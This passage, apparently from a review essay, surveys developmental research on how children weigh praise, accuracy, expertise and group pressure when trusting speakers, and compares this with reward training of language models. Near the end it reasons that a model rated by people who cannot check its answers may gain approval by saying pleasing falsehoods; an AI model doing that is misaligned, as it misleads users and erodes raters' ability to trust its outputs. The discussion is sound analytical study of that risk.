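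Children in the youngest class, who were nearly four on average, asked the rewarding teacher 79% of the time and accepted the names she gave 80% of the time. The figures were 70% and 73% in the middle class and 71% and 69% in the oldest. All six figures are higher than the 67% that Sobel and Finiasz found when they pooled experiments on accuracy and expertise.

However, the children had no evidence that the other teacher was a better source, because neither had a record of accuracy and the experimenter said that both knew what the objects were called. Tang and colleagues suggest that children might infer that a teacher who rewards the right behaviour is competent, but concede that the children may simply have preferred her. Lele finished everything he started, so the children never saw whether the teacher who praised him would have praised a failure too.

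Other explanations are possible. A flat remark about a finished tower might seem cold, in which case children lost trust in the neutral teacher rather than gaining trust in the rewarding one. The published procedure also has a red rewarding teacher and a blue neutral one, with no mention of swapping the colours, so some children may just have liked red.

In a second experiment, with 176 other children, one teacher gave Lele prizes without praise and the other gave praise without prizes. The youngest class showed no preference. Some groups of older children favoured the teacher who gave prizes, but the pattern varied by sex and by question. A teacher who gives prizes is hardly more likely than one who gives praise to know the name of an unfamiliar object, so the groups that favoured the prize-giver were probably going by how much they liked her.

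### Bystanders who nod

A nod at a name has more to do with whether the name is right than praise for Lele's tower does. In *Children assess informant reliability using bystanders' non‐verbal cues* (Fusaro and Harris, 2008), four-year-olds watched two adults give different names for an unfamiliar object. Two bystanders nodded and smiled whenever one of the adults spoke, and frowned and shook their heads at the other. The children mostly agreed with the adult the bystanders approved of.

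Four-year-olds seem able to reject a group's claim when they can see that it is wrong. Boseovski, Marble and Hughes (2016), in *Role of Expertise, Consensus, and Informational Valence in Children's Performance Judgments*, describe a 2014 experiment by Schillaci and Kelemen in which a group and a dissenter disagreed about what an object was for. When both uses were plausible, such as pounding fruit and knocking in fence posts, children sided with the group. But when the group said that something like a sieve was for drinking from, four-year-olds rejected the idea, while three-year-olds showed no consistent pattern in their answers.

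Some children side with a majority that is visibly wrong. In a 2010 study by Corriveau and Harris, preschoolers agreed with adults who had made an obvious mistake about the length of some lines, but judged lines correctly when alone afterwards. They had evidently gone along with the adults without changing their own view.

### Good news and bad news

Children often accept favourable judgements more readily than unfavourable ones, a tendency called positivity bias. The children with the envelopes never had to accept bad news, but Boseovski (2012), in *Trust in testimony about strangers*, tested this bias against speakers' past accuracy. The 109 children in the main task, aged three to seven, watched four films of people behaving kindly or unkindly, for example by helping to build a sandcastle or knocking one down. After each film, one speaker correctly called the person nice or mean, and another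 said the opposite. The children then saw pictures of two strangers. The accurate speaker called one nice and the other mean, and the inaccurate speaker disagreed both times.

Children agreed with the accurate speaker on 75% of trials when she called a stranger nice, but on 38.5% when she called a stranger mean. Nearly half the children called both strangers nice, and about a quarter agreed with the accurate speaker both times.

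The speaker's past accuracy still made some difference. Children called a stranger nice on 75% of trials when the accurate speaker had said so, compared with about 61% when the inaccurate one had. Another 24 children, who saw the pictures without hearing either speaker, said "nice" 87.5% of the time. Children were therefore biased toward "nice" even without hearing a speaker, and hearing someone say "mean" weakened that bias.

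A strong expectation can make it reasonable to doubt an accurate speaker. If a child is roughly 87.5% sure that a stranger is nice, the odds are seven to one. The accurate speaker has been right four times out of four, or five out of six with the same two imaginary cases as before, so her saying "mean" favors meanness by five to one. The stranger is still slightly more likely to be nice, at seven to five. But this calculation makes the child's doubt look more reasonable by leaving out the other speaker, who has always been wrong and says "nice." A child who also treated that as a sign of meanness would conclude that the stranger is probably mean.

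The films were also limited in that each child saw only kind people or only unkind people, because younger children had trouble with a mixture. A speaker who was right every time might therefore have been someone who calls everybody nice, or everybody mean, just as one of the teachers called every tracing great. The children had no evidence that either speaker could tell kind people from unkind ones.

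The bias can also outweigh expertise. In the first experiment by Boseovski and colleagues, 96 children, nearly all aged four to eight, heard about a child who had drawn a picture or played some music. They couldn't see or hear the work. An expert, another child who practised every day and had taken many classes, judged the work, and one or three beginners gave the opposite verdict. Participants thought the expert was right 95% of the time when she called the work "very good" and 19% of the time when she called it "very bad". The number of beginners who disagreed with her made little difference.

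Six- to eight-year-olds recognised that the critic was an expert, and named her 75% of the time when asked whom they would like to learn from, but they did not say that she was right.

The wording of the criticism mattered a great deal. In a second experiment, with 48 children, the expert said that the picture "still needs work" and had some mistakes, while the beginners said it was finished and had none. This time, about four in five children believed the expert. Half of them mentioned expertise, or the lack of it, when explaining their choice, compared with about one in ten in the first experiment. The gentler wording may have made the expert seem helpful. It also changed the question, since whether a picture has mistakes sounds more factual than whether it is very bad.

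Giving the expert a good reason to be blunt didn't have the same effect. In *Is honesty always the best policy?* (Marble, Boseovski and Hill, 2021), 121 children heard similar stories in which the expert always said "very bad". In one version she had promised the teacher to tell the truth, in another she was the teacher's helper, and in a third she had no special role. Only 23% of the children thought she was right, and her role made no clear difference.

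Yet when the expert had promised to tell the truth, 85% of children said she should tell the teacher that the work was very bad, compared with 49% when she was a helper and 43% when she had no role. Most six- to eight-year-olds thought she should keep her promise by telling the artist too. They understood what honesty required of her but still said the people who disagreed with her were right. Some may have thought she was sincere but mistaken. Others may have felt it was unkind to say that a child's drawing was very bad, in which case their answers reflect what they were willing to say more than what they believed.

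Politeness can't fully explain the bias, because the bias has also affected how readily children reach toward an animal. A child who is only being polite has no reason to reach toward one she thinks might bite. *Content counts* (Marble and Boseovski, 2020) describes an experiment in which a zookeeper and a motherly woman disagreed about an unfamiliar animal, the cuscus. One said it was small and cuddly, and the other said it was dirty and hunted other creatures. Three- to five-year-olds tended to believe the zookeeper whichever description she gave. Six- and seven-year-olds believed whoever gave the pleasant description. How readily they reached into a crate that supposedly held the animal also depended on the pleasant description, not on the zookeeper's expertise.

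### A pleasant speaker or a pleasant verdict?

A person who praises a drawing usually seems nicer than one who criticises it, so these children might have been following the nicer person, as many did in the experiments with mean experts. In *Trait or testimony?*, Croce and Boseovski (2020) separated niceness from praise by telling 123 children aged four to eight about a nice girl who said a painting looked very bad and a mean girl who said it looked very good. Both girls had taken many art classes, and the children couldn't see the painting.

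Of the 123 children, 97 said that the mean girl was right. Only 13 of the 24 four-year-olds chose her, compared with 23 of the 24 eight-year-olds. Three-quarters of the children explained their choice by citing the favourable verdict, as in "Because she said it was good." The children still described her as mean, and as a group they would rather have been friends with the nice critic.

So the verdict mattered more than the speaker's character, at least when neither girl was more likely to know the answer. The steep rise with age is surprising, because children get better at judging sources over the same years. Croce and Boseovski suggest that older children expect more firmly that things will be good, and so are more sceptical of anyone who contradicts them. However, in Boseovski's 2012 study and in the experiment with very good and very bad drawings, age made no clear difference to whom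 children believed.

### Does seeing the work make the difference?

Children discounted empty praise in the tracing experiments but preferred praise to criticism in most of the others. Asaba and colleagues suggest that the results differ because children in the earlier experiments knew only what the speakers said about the work. Unable to check the verdicts, those children may have relied on how nice the speakers seemed. The table compares four experiments, treating the selective, accurate or expert speaker as the better source.

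| Experiment | Did children first see what the speakers were judging? | Verdict of the better source | Verdict of the other source | Choices favouring the better source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asaba and colleagues, forty children | Yes | Great | Great (about a different tracing) | 72.5% |
| Boseovski, trials with an unfavourable verdict | Yes | Mean | Nice | 38.5% |
| Boseovski and colleagues, harsh criticism | No | Very bad | Very good | 19% |
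| Boseovski and colleagues, mild criticism | No | Still needs work | Finished | About 80% |

Seeing the work must help somewhat, because a child who never sees any can't find out whether a teacher's praise depends on its quality, but it can't fully explain the results. The children in the second row had seen people behave well or badly and knew which speaker had described them correctly, yet most rejected her when she said "mean". Those in the last row had seen nothing and mostly believed the critic. The results track the harshness of the better source's verdict more closely than what the children had seen. This reading is tentative because the four experiments also differ in other ways, such as whether the speakers were judging a person or a piece of work.

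A small change to the tracing experiment would test this. Both teachers could look at the same hidden tracing, and the selective one could call it "okay" while the other calls it "great." By the earlier arithmetic, "okay" from the selective teacher lowers the chance that the tracing is good to 0.2, and "great" from the other teacher doesn't raise it. A child who still called the tracing good would be choosing a pleasant verdict over evidence that most children her age can use. None of these experiments included this condition.

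None of these experiments compared a speaker who approves of the child with one who has been accurate. In Asaba and colleagues' study, both teachers approved of the child's work. In Tang and colleagues' study, the teacher rewarded somebody else. The favourable judgments in the other experiments were about strangers, other children's work or an animal. A direct test could use two women, one who praises everything the child says but calls a spoon a duck, and another who names the spoon correctly but doesn't react to the child. The two would then disagree about a new object.

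Croce and Boseovski suggest future research on judgements of the child herself, which they think children might respond to differently. They could, because young children already overestimate how well they have done, according to studies cited by Asaba and colleagues. A flatterer would be telling them what they already believe, so they would have less reason to notice that she was wrong.

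## Is selective trust reasoning or simple association?

Much simpler learning could produce children's preference for accurate speakers, so the preference alone doesn't show that they reason about what speakers know. Harder tests suggest that many five-year-olds do. Two-year-olds aren't reliably selective in similar tests, and the evidence for the ages in between is mixed.

### What a wrong name might tell a child

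A child who hears a puppet call a shoe a duck could draw several conclusions. She might expect only that the puppet will probably misname the next object too, which psychologists call behaviour matching. She might form a bad impression of the puppet in general, which is a halo effect in reverse. Or she might infer a trait or state of knowledge that explains the mistake, such as the puppet not knowing many words.

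Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011), in *The good, the strong, and the accurate*, worked out what results to expect under each of these possibilities, then tested 60 children aged three to five. Half the children watched one puppet name four familiar objects correctly while another got them all wrong. The other half watched one puppet lift boxes and baskets that the other couldn't move. All the children then heard the two puppets give different names for a new object, and saw a pair of arms lift a block but not whose arms they were. They also predicted how well each puppet would do at five activities, including throwing basketballs and sharing cookies, and rated how smart, strong and nice each one was.

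If children go by a general impression, both a strong puppet and an accurate one should seem better at everything, including naming. If they match behaviour, the accurate puppet should seem better only at naming. If they infer a trait, the accurate puppet should also seem smart and likely to know other facts, but no better at basketball.

| Percentage of children who... | After seeing the puppets name objects | After seeing the puppets lift things |
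|---|---|---|
| accepted the better puppet's new name | 73 | 68 |
| thought the better puppet had lifted the block | 37 | 80 |
| favoured her for nearly all the other activities | 22 | 67 |
| favoured her on both of the other traits | 24 | 66 |

Strength produced a large halo effect and accuracy hardly any, so a general good impression is unlikely to explain why children trust accurate speakers. (The 68% who accepted the strong puppet's name is not quite statistically significant.) It is harder to choose between trait inference and behaviour matching. Children rated the accurate puppet as smarter, which fits trait inference, but they didn't expect her to know more about what animals eat. Fusaro and colleagues still reject strict behaviour matching, because in earlier experiments children who had heard two speakers name objects went on to trust the accurate one about what objects are for and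 about the rules of a new game. The researchers suggest that children think of speakers as more or less expert users of the language.

Independent evidence also suggests that young children have difficulty reasoning about traits. Five-year-olds are worse than seven- and eight-year-olds at predicting a story character's behaviour from the character's past behaviour. This requires inferring a trait from the past behaviour and then using the trait to predict new behaviour, and preschoolers tend to manage either step alone better than both together.

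### Trust as rational inference

Sobel and Kushnir (2013), in *Knowledge matters*, argue that children evaluate testimony much as they evaluate evidence about causes, using what they already understand about people and things to interpret it. If so, a speaker's record should matter only where it is relevant. Sobel and Corriveau (2010) give the example of a plumber, who may be reliable about toilets but not worth consulting about politics. In some experiments, preschoolers respect this limit. When one person was good at naming toys and another was good at fixing them, children asked the first for a name and took a broken toy to the second.

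Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. The learner assumes that a speaker either knows the right name or doesn't, and either wants to help or to mislead. A speaker who knows has the correct name in mind. One who doesn't know has picked one of the possible names at random, and because the model allows four names, she will have the right one a quarter of the time. A helpful speaker usually says the name she has in mind, and an unhelpful one usually says something else. The learner then reasons backwards from what the speaker says, using Bayes' rule:

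P(name, knowledge, helpfulness | what she says) ∝ P(what she says | name, knowledge, helpfulness) × P(name) × P(knowledge) × P(helpfulness).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last three terms are what the learner believed beforehand. A child who already knows that the object is a spoon can learn about the speaker from the name the speaker gives it. When she doesn't know the object, she can use what she has learned about the speaker to judge whether the name is likely to be right.

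When the model mildly expected people to be knowledgeable and helpful (0.6 for each), its predictions correlated at 0.82 with four-year-olds' choices in four experiments. The experiments covered past accuracy, familiar teachers, majorities and a puppet described as a liar. Versions of the model with only knowledge or only helpfulness did worse. To fit three-year-olds' choices, Shafto and colleagues had to raise the expected helpfulness to 0.9 and make it harder to change, which would explain why children this age follow a speaker even after hearing that he always lies. They acknowledge that three-year-olds may instead not understand the word "liar". Eaves and Shafto later studied a wider age range and again found that children's reasoning about intentions changes with age, but found no appreciable change in their reasoning about knowledge.

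A good model fit shows that children's choices resemble those of a rational learner, but not how children make those choices. Shafto and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about the mechanism.

### Planets and cooks

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, in *Who Knows?* (2016), compares planets with cooks to illustrate this gap between behaviour and mechanism. A planet's orbit follows a rule that only astronomers know, whereas a cook who waits for the oil to smoke before frying knows her rule and can state it. Heyes thinks that animals, and children under four or five, are usually like planets when they learn from others. Their behaviour fits rules such as "copy when uncertain", but it comes from associative learning, the general process of linking one event with another. Prediction error drives this learning. The more an outcome differs from what the learner expected, the more the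 link changes.

One of her examples is an experiment with frog-eating bats. The bats learned to find food at a loudspeaker playing one sound, and could then also feed at a second loudspeaker, which played a different sound and where another bat was feeding. Bats whose food at the first loudspeaker had become unreliable switched to the second, as though following the rule "copy when dissatisfied". But when the experimenters played only the second sound, satisfied and dissatisfied bats approached it equally often. The dissatisfied bats had switched because they had come to like the first sound less, not because they had learned more from the other bat.

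A similar explanation can account for some of children's behavior. In a 2008 study by Williamson and others, three-year-olds who had struggled with a jammed drawer were more likely than other children to copy an adult's odd way of opening a drawer. They might have reasoned that their own method had failed, but the jam also surprised them, and surprise makes learners pay more attention to what happens next.

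Heyes's argument applies less directly to children's trust in speakers. *When does social learning become cultural learning?* (Heyes, 2017) covers only children copying actions, and leaves out studies in which they accept or reject what someone tells them. Other researchers have nonetheless drawn on her work to explain selective trust. In their explanation, the accurate speaker's words match what the child sees, while the inaccurate speaker's words keep producing prediction errors. The child therefore pays more attention to the accurate speaker and learns more of her new words. It isn't obvious that attention should shift this way, since surprise is supposed to have made the children with the jammed drawer pay more attention.

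### The same evidence, two learners

Suppose one woman names three familiar objects correctly and another gets all three wrong. A Bayesian learner and an associative learner both watch.

The Bayesian learner starts with an even chance that each woman knows the names. For simplicity, she assumes that both want to help. She expects a woman who knows to be right 95% of the time, allowing for slips, and a woman who is guessing to be right 25% of the time. After three right answers, the chance that the woman knows is

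(0.5 × 0.95³) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.25³) = 0.98.

For three wrong answers, 0.05 and 0.75 replace 0.95 and 0.25, and the result is about 0.0003.

The associative learner has no concept of knowing. She has a level of trust in each woman, starting at 0.5, and moves it after every answer:

new trust = old trust + 0.3 × (outcome − old trust).

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the part in brackets is the prediction error. Three right answers raise trust to 0.65, 0.76 and then 0.83. Three wrong answers instead lower it to 0.17.

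Both learners will prefer the accurate woman when a new object comes up, so an experimenter who sees only which woman a child chooses can't tell which kind of learner the child is. The gap between 0.98 and 0.83 means little, because 0.98 is the chance that she knows the objects' names and 0.83 is closer to a forecast of her next answer. The Bayesian learner's forecast of a correct answer is 94% for the accurate woman and 25% for the other.

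In Ronfard and Lane's sticker game, the timing of a speaker's error made no robust difference, which fits Bayesian learning but doesn't rule out association. If a speaker is wrong once and right twice, the Bayesian learner ends up with the same trust in any order, while the associative learner ends up with a trust of 0.68 when the error came first and 0.53 when it came last. But an associative learner could also match the sticker game result if each new answer moved her trust less than the one before. The formula given earlier for that game describes such a learner, whose steps shrink from 0.4 to 0.29 to 0.22.

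Blindfolding the speaker is a better way to distinguish reasoning from association. A woman who can't see the objects will mislabel them whether or not she knows their names, so a Bayesian learner can't infer from her errors whether she knows them.

| What the woman did | Bayesian learner: chance that she knows | Associative learner: trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three right answers | 0.98 | 0.83 |
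| Three wrong answers | 0.0003 | 0.17 |
| Three wrong answers while blindfolded | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Children's behaviour on this test is inconsistent: they excused uninformed errors in the tunnel game but not when blindfolded speakers misnamed objects. The test also separates reasoning from association less clearly than it appears to in the table. In standard theories of associative learning, the effect of an error is divided among everything present when it occurs. If the scarf starts at zero and takes half of each adjustment, trust in the woman herself falls only to 0.34. An associative learner could therefore partly excuse her without understanding that she couldn't see.

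### Learning about the speaker afterwards

The learners should also differ if the child finds out how accurate the speakers are only after they have taught her a word. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 42 five-year-olds. The experimenter said that she was building a toy and needed a part called a "Mido". On a screen, two women each pointed to a different object and said it was the Mido. The child then watched the women name familiar things, and one of them called a baby a car and an apple a house. The experimenter, who had been out of the room, came back and asked which object was the Mido.

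When the women taught the word, the child had no reason to attend to one more than the other. If learning depends on attention during the teaching, she should have learned both links equally well and now have to guess. The Bayesian learner can instead reweigh what she heard. Someone guessing between two objects would be right half the time, so by the same arithmetic as before, the accurate woman's object has about a 94% chance of being the Mido.

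Of the 42 children, 29 (69%) chose the accurate woman's object, eight chose the other woman's and five chose both or neither. When the experimenter later showed the objects on paper without the women, 31 children (74%) chose the accurate woman's object. While the women named familiar things, the children had looked at each woman for almost the same time, about 28 seconds.

Of the 29 children who chose the accurate woman's object, 16 said they did so because of how well the women named things. Only one child who chose differently gave this reason. Of the 25 who didn't mention naming, 13 chose the accurate woman's object. Schütte and colleagues treat this as chance, but the other 12 include children who picked both objects or neither, so the 25 may have had a weaker preference for her object. All but two of the 42 children could say which woman was better at naming things, so at least 11 knew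 this and still didn't choose her object.

The experiment rules out biased attention as a full explanation, but it doesn't rule out association. Even pigeons can change how they act on earlier learning when they get new information. In an experiment that Heyes describes, pigeons watched another pigeon peck for one reward and step on a lever for a different one. The experimenters then made one reward less attractive to the watching pigeons, which were then less likely to copy the action that had earned it. A child could similarly connect an object with a woman, later connect the woman with mistakes, and come to like the object less. The best evidence against this is that over half of the successful children could give the relevant reason. By Heyes's standard, those children were knowingly following a rule, unless they chose first and found the reason afterwards.

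A related experiment by Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel suggests that the result also holds with only one speaker. Children aged about five heard a speaker name two new objects and then name familiar ones. They relied less on the new names if she got the familiar ones wrong.

### What changes between two and five

*The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust* (Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking to compare five-year-olds with children who had just turned two. An accurate and an inaccurate speaker each called a different plush toy a "toma". When an experimenter asked for the toma, 26 of 36 five-year-olds chose the accurate speaker's toy. When he asked instead for a "blicket", a word nobody had used, 25 chose the inaccurate speaker's toy. They had evidently rejected her name for that toy, so it could be the blicket. The five-year-olds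 hadn't looked longer at the accurate speaker while she taught the word, and how long they looked at her didn't predict their choices.

A child can look at a speaker without listening to her, so looking times are an imperfect measure of attention. But Schmid and colleagues also cite a 2009 experiment by Sabbagh and Shafman in which four- and five-year-olds had listened well enough to repeat what an ignorant speaker had called an object, yet didn't accept that this was its name.

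The two-year-olds showed no preference, either in where they looked or in which toy they handed over. Hearing the word twice as often didn't help. In another study, the speakers taught different words for the two toys, so there was no conflict. Two-year-olds then looked at the correct toy when they heard its name, whichever speaker had taught it. So they could learn words in this setting, even though they couldn't choose between speakers who disagreed.

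Two-year-olds' failure to trust selectively is hard to explain if selective trust is only association. Eight-month-olds already follow a face's gaze more quickly if that face has been a good guide before, so two-year-olds should be able to connect a person with success. They might still fail for another reason, such as having to remember both who was accurate and who named which toy. The researchers didn't preregister these analyses, and the toddlers chose at chance when handing over toys even when the speakers didn't disagree.

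Some earlier studies found that toddlers learn fewer words from a speaker who has misnamed things. Schmid and colleagues point out that toddlers in such studies also did worse with words they already knew. An adult who calls a ball a shoe may confuse toddlers generally, without making them distrust her in particular.

### Two processes in one child

Children might also use both kinds of thinking. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, in *The Development of Selective Trust* (2018), propose that a quick, automatic process supplies a first answer, which a slower, more effortful process sometimes overrules. In the quick process, children trust a lone speaker or, if there are several, whoever seems better overall. In the slow process, they work out what each person is good at.

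In an experiment cited in support, the same children did two similar tasks. When one character was better than the other, for example strong instead of weak, children chose the better one for every problem, including those unrelated to strength. When one character was strong and the other knowledgeable, neither was better overall, and children matched each character to the right kind of problem. Only children who could say which character was smart and which was strong managed this. Children with better executive function also did better, but only when neither character was better overall.

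If this account is right, most experiments on selective trust provide little evidence about reasoning. In the usual two-informant task, one speaker is right and the other is wrong, so even a child capable of more can answer correctly just by trusting the better one. The account also fits the finding that three-year-olds keep following a lone adult who misleads them.

One difficulty is that Hermes and colleagues report a halo from accuracy as well as from strength, with children choosing the accurate character even to lift things. But in the puppet experiment by Fusaro and colleagues, only 37% thought the accurate puppet had lifted the block. Another difficulty is that a two-process explanation can fit almost any result unless it specifies in advance which process will operate. Hermes and colleagues do make some predictions that could fail. They predict that rushed or distracted adults will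 fall back on the same rules of thumb as young children, and that quick answers will come with poorer explanations.

### What this means for the comparison with reward training

Reward training resembles associative learning more than Bayesian learning, because it strengthens high-scoring outputs without requiring a representation of why they scored well. If association is enough to explain selective trust, a child and a reward-trained model may learn in broadly similar ways, and the main difference is what counts as success. For the child in the naming task, success means that a speaker's word matches a spoon she can see, while in RLHF it means that people prefer the output.

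Suppose the associative learner couldn't check any names herself, and the outcome in her formula was 1 whenever a bystander smiled at the speaker. A woman who was wrong three times but got three smiles would end up with a trust of 0.83, the same as one who was right three times. An associative child favors accurate speakers only as long as some of her feedback depends on accuracy.

A child who reasons can also protect herself by considering what a smile depends on. If the bystander smiles at both right and wrong names, the Bayesian learner's estimate stays at 0.50. The four- and five-year-olds who discounted indiscriminate praise seem to have reasoned in a similar way. But if children usually rely on a quick impression of who is better, they could discount such praise in one task and be misled by a pleasant manner in the next.

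Evidence that children reason about speakers would not rule out that reward-trained models can too. A simple training rule can produce complicated behavior, just as simple changes in the connections between brain cells may underlie a child's reasoning. Shafto and colleagues' caution about mechanism therefore applies to models as well. To find out whether a model distinguishes a speaker who knows from one who merely pleases, researchers need to test it on cases like the blindfold and the Mido, where relying on a record of successes would give the wrong answer or none.

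## How much does approval shape what children say and the words they learn?

Parents rarely praise or correct a young child's grammar. They usually approve or disapprove of what she says based on whether it is true, so their approval can help her learn the right words for things they can both see. But children also say what pleases people. Four-year-olds sometimes agree aloud with a group they can see is wrong, and many five- and six-year-olds praise a drawing more highly when the artist is in the room.

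### The theory that approval teaches words

The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave reward the central role in learning to talk. He argued in *Verbal Behavior* (1957) that people keep saying whatever has brought them a reward. A child who says "biscuit" and gets a biscuit will say it again. A child who says "doll" on seeing a doll may not want anything, but adults reward her with attention or approval. Because they do this mainly when a doll is there, the sight of a doll comes to prompt the word. Skinner also recognised that if listeners reward a good story more than an accurate one, the speaker begins to exaggerate.

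The philosopher W. V. Quine used a similar idea to explain how words get their meaning. *Word and Object* (1960) describes how society rewards a child for saying "red" when she is looking at something red. "Ouch" is harder to teach because nobody else can feel the child's pain, so adults have to go by winces and visible bumps. Quine later added that a learner must see both the object and that the speaker sees it. In his account, approval ties a word to a thing only if the person approving can somehow tell that the thing is there.

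Noam Chomsky attacked Skinner's theory in a 1959 review. Steven Pinker's *Language Acquisition* explains Chomsky's argument that children master subtle and abstract rules of language without explicit instruction. This is a stronger objection to Skinner's account of grammar than to his account of names for visible things. But a child can learn a name without approval too. In the two-informant task, she accepts "fep" as the name of the toilet flapper after hearing an adult use it, often before she has said the word herself and anyone has had a chance to approve.

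### What parents approve of

In 1970, Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon checked whether parents reward good grammar. They used Brown's recordings of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents at home. They compared the grammar of sentences that a parent had answered with approval, such as "That's right" or "Very good", with the grammar of sentences that a parent had answered with disapproval, such as "No" or "That's wrong".

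Seedhouse (2010), in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, quotes their conclusion that there was not "even a shred of evidence" that approval depended on grammar. Approval depended on whether the parent thought the child's meaning was true. When Adam said "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday", which is grammatical, his mother told him he was wrong. When Eve said "He a girl" about her mother, her mother agreed.

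Roger Brown, Courtney Cazden and Ursula Bellugi found it odd in 1969 that children whose parents reward truth and ignore grammar usually grow up to speak grammatically and not especially truthfully. Approval therefore can't be the main reason children learn grammar, and early approval for telling the truth doesn't guarantee an honest adult.

Three children are too few to generalise from, but later studies found the same pattern. In *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984) studied 40 mother-child pairs and again found that explicit approval didn't depend on grammar. In *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) analysed four college-educated mothers' conversations with their two-year-olds. The mothers explicitly approved of roughly one remark in seven and explicitly corrected about 3%. All these reactions concerned the meaning or truth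 of what the child had said, except one mother's approval of her child's saying "please".

More than four-fifths of these children's remarks got neither explicit approval nor explicit correction. Demetras and colleagues didn't count approval of behaviour, such as "good" for something the child had done. The children therefore got more praise than these figures include, but little of it was for their words. A toddler who learned only from explicit reactions to her speech would have much less feedback to use than a model in RLHF.

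### Correction without disapproval

Parents do react to grammar in less obvious ways. The mothers in the study by Demetras and colleagues mostly continued the conversation after a well-formed remark, and three of the four mostly asked a clarifying question after a badly formed one. One child said that "some-by-body" had taken something outside. The mother corrected the word by repeating the sentence with "somebody", then approved of the child's claim by agreeing that it was all gone.

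Seedhouse argues that Brown and Hanlon missed corrections of this kind because they searched only for phrases such as "That's wrong". In one of Brown's transcripts, Adam asks whether a carpenter "did took" his pencil sharpener. His mother repeats the question with "take", and a few lines later Adam says "did he take it?" But Seedhouse chose a handful of such exchanges from a single two-hour transcript, and Adam may already have known both forms.

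Chouinard and Clark (2003) provide more systematic evidence in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*. They followed three children learning English and two learning French between the ages of two and four. Adults often check what a child means by saying it back in the conventional form. Since only the wording changes, the child can infer that it is a correction. Adults reformulated errors more often than they repeated correct sentences, and the children often took up the corrected form.

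The value of such feedback is disputed. Marcus (1993) objected in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* that parents also repeat and question many correct sentences. He calculated that a child relying on differences in parents' replies would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical. This is a serious problem if a reply only signals that something may be wrong, but less serious for a reformulation, which also contains the correct form.

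A mother who turns "did he took" into "did he take" shows her child the correct form, and she may be pleased with the child as she does so. The child can therefore learn grammar from other people's responses without learning it from their approval. This is more like the stage of training in which developers show a model examples of good answers than the later stage in which they score the model's own answers.

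### When approval favours the truth

Talk with a two-year-old is mostly about things close at hand. Her mother can see the dog she is naming, so she can approve of "dog" and correct "cat". As the child gets older, she talks more about what happened at nursery or how she feels, and her mother can check less of what she says.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an adult can check a fraction *v* of what a child says, and then approves of it only if it is true. When she can't check, she approves half the time whether it is true or not. The child's true statements win approval with probability

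*v* + (1 − *v*) × 0.5,

and her false ones with probability (1 − *v*) × 0.5. The difference between them is *v*. If the adult can check 80% of what she hears, she approves of 90% of true statements and 10% of false ones. If she can check only 20%, the figures are 60% and 40%, and if she can check nothing, truth has no advantage at all.

Some falsehoods are also more pleasant to hear than the truth. Suppose the adult approves of pleasing falsehoods 90% of the time when she can't check them. If she can check 20% of the child's statements, such falsehoods win approval 72% of the time, compared with 60% for the truth. A child who wanted only approval would do better to say the pleasing thing until the adult could check about 29% of the child's statements. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a person rating a chatbot's answer about something they can't check.

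Brown and Hanlon's finding therefore supports a limited version of Quine's idea. Approval can connect words with things when the person approving can see the things and cares whether the words fit them. The finding doesn't show that parental approval tracks truth in general, because the evidence comes from very young children chatting at home, where adults can see most of what the children talk about.

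### Saying what the group says

Children sometimes say things they can see are false. In 1956, the psychologist Solomon Asch reported that adults who heard a whole group misjudge the length of a line agreed with the group about a third of the time. *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (Haun and Tomasello, 2011) adapted this experiment for German four-year-olds.

Four children from the same kindergarten sat in separate booths, each with a picture book. The left page showed a large, a medium and a small animal, which the experimenter called the daddy, mummy and baby. The right page showed one of them again, and the children took turns saying which it was. Three of the books were identical, but on 12 of the 18 spoken rounds the fourth book had a different animal on the right. The child with that book always answered last, so on those rounds she first heard three classmates give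 what looked to her like the wrong answer.

These children were right 97% of the time when the books matched. When the books differed, they gave their classmates' answer on 37.5% of rounds, and 18 of the 24 did so at least once. They also took longer to reply when the books differed, about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.6.

The children may have decided that the others knew better. To test this, Haun and Tomasello ran a second experiment with 18 new groups. A lamp in each booth now signaled whether the child should answer aloud or point silently, so that only the experimenter could see. In both cases, the child heard her classmates' answers first. The table shows what children did when their book differed from the others.

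| Answer | Aloud | Pointing privately |
|---|---|---|
| What was in the child's own book | 64.8% | 86.1% |
| What the classmates had said | 31.5% | 9.3% |
| Neither | 3.7% | 4.6% |

If the classmates had changed children's minds about the picture, children should have followed them just as often in private. Some of the 9.3% of private answers that matched the classmates' were probably careless mistakes. Children pointed to the other wrong animal, which nobody had named, 4.6% of the time. If careless mistakes fall equally on both wrong animals, the group influenced only about 5% of private answers, compared with about 28% of spoken ones.

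The comparison is weakened because children gave their public answers aloud but their private answers by pointing. A child who has just heard "baby" three times may repeat it because the word comes to mind easily, and pointing doesn't require her to say it. A better test would have children whisper some answers to the experimenter and say others aloud to everyone. Girls conformed about twice as often as boys in the first experiment but not in the second, and Haun and Tomasello say they can't explain why.

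Other evidence suggests that the presence of peers affects what children do well before age four. In *Children conform the behavior of peers* (Haun, Rekers and Tomasello, 2014), two-year-olds who had found one way to solve a problem watched other children use another. The two-year-olds switched about half the time, and much more often when those children were still in the room. Chimpanzees and orangutans hardly ever switched. However, the toddlers were choosing how to do something and didn't have to say anything they thought was false.

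### A wrong answer and a good bridge

In an earlier experiment, *Preschoolers (Sometimes) Defer to the Majority in Making Simple Perceptual Judgments*, Corriveau and Harris (2010) used a practical problem to find out what children really thought. They first asked three- and four-year-olds to point to the longest of three lines, and all the children chose correctly on their own. The children then watched films in which three women pointed to the same shorter line, and the experimenter again asked each child which line they thought was big.

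Most children stuck with what they saw. In two experiments with 40 children each, they chose the same wrong line as the women on 20% and 26% of trials. Carelessness can explain hardly any of these errors, because the children never chose the other short line.

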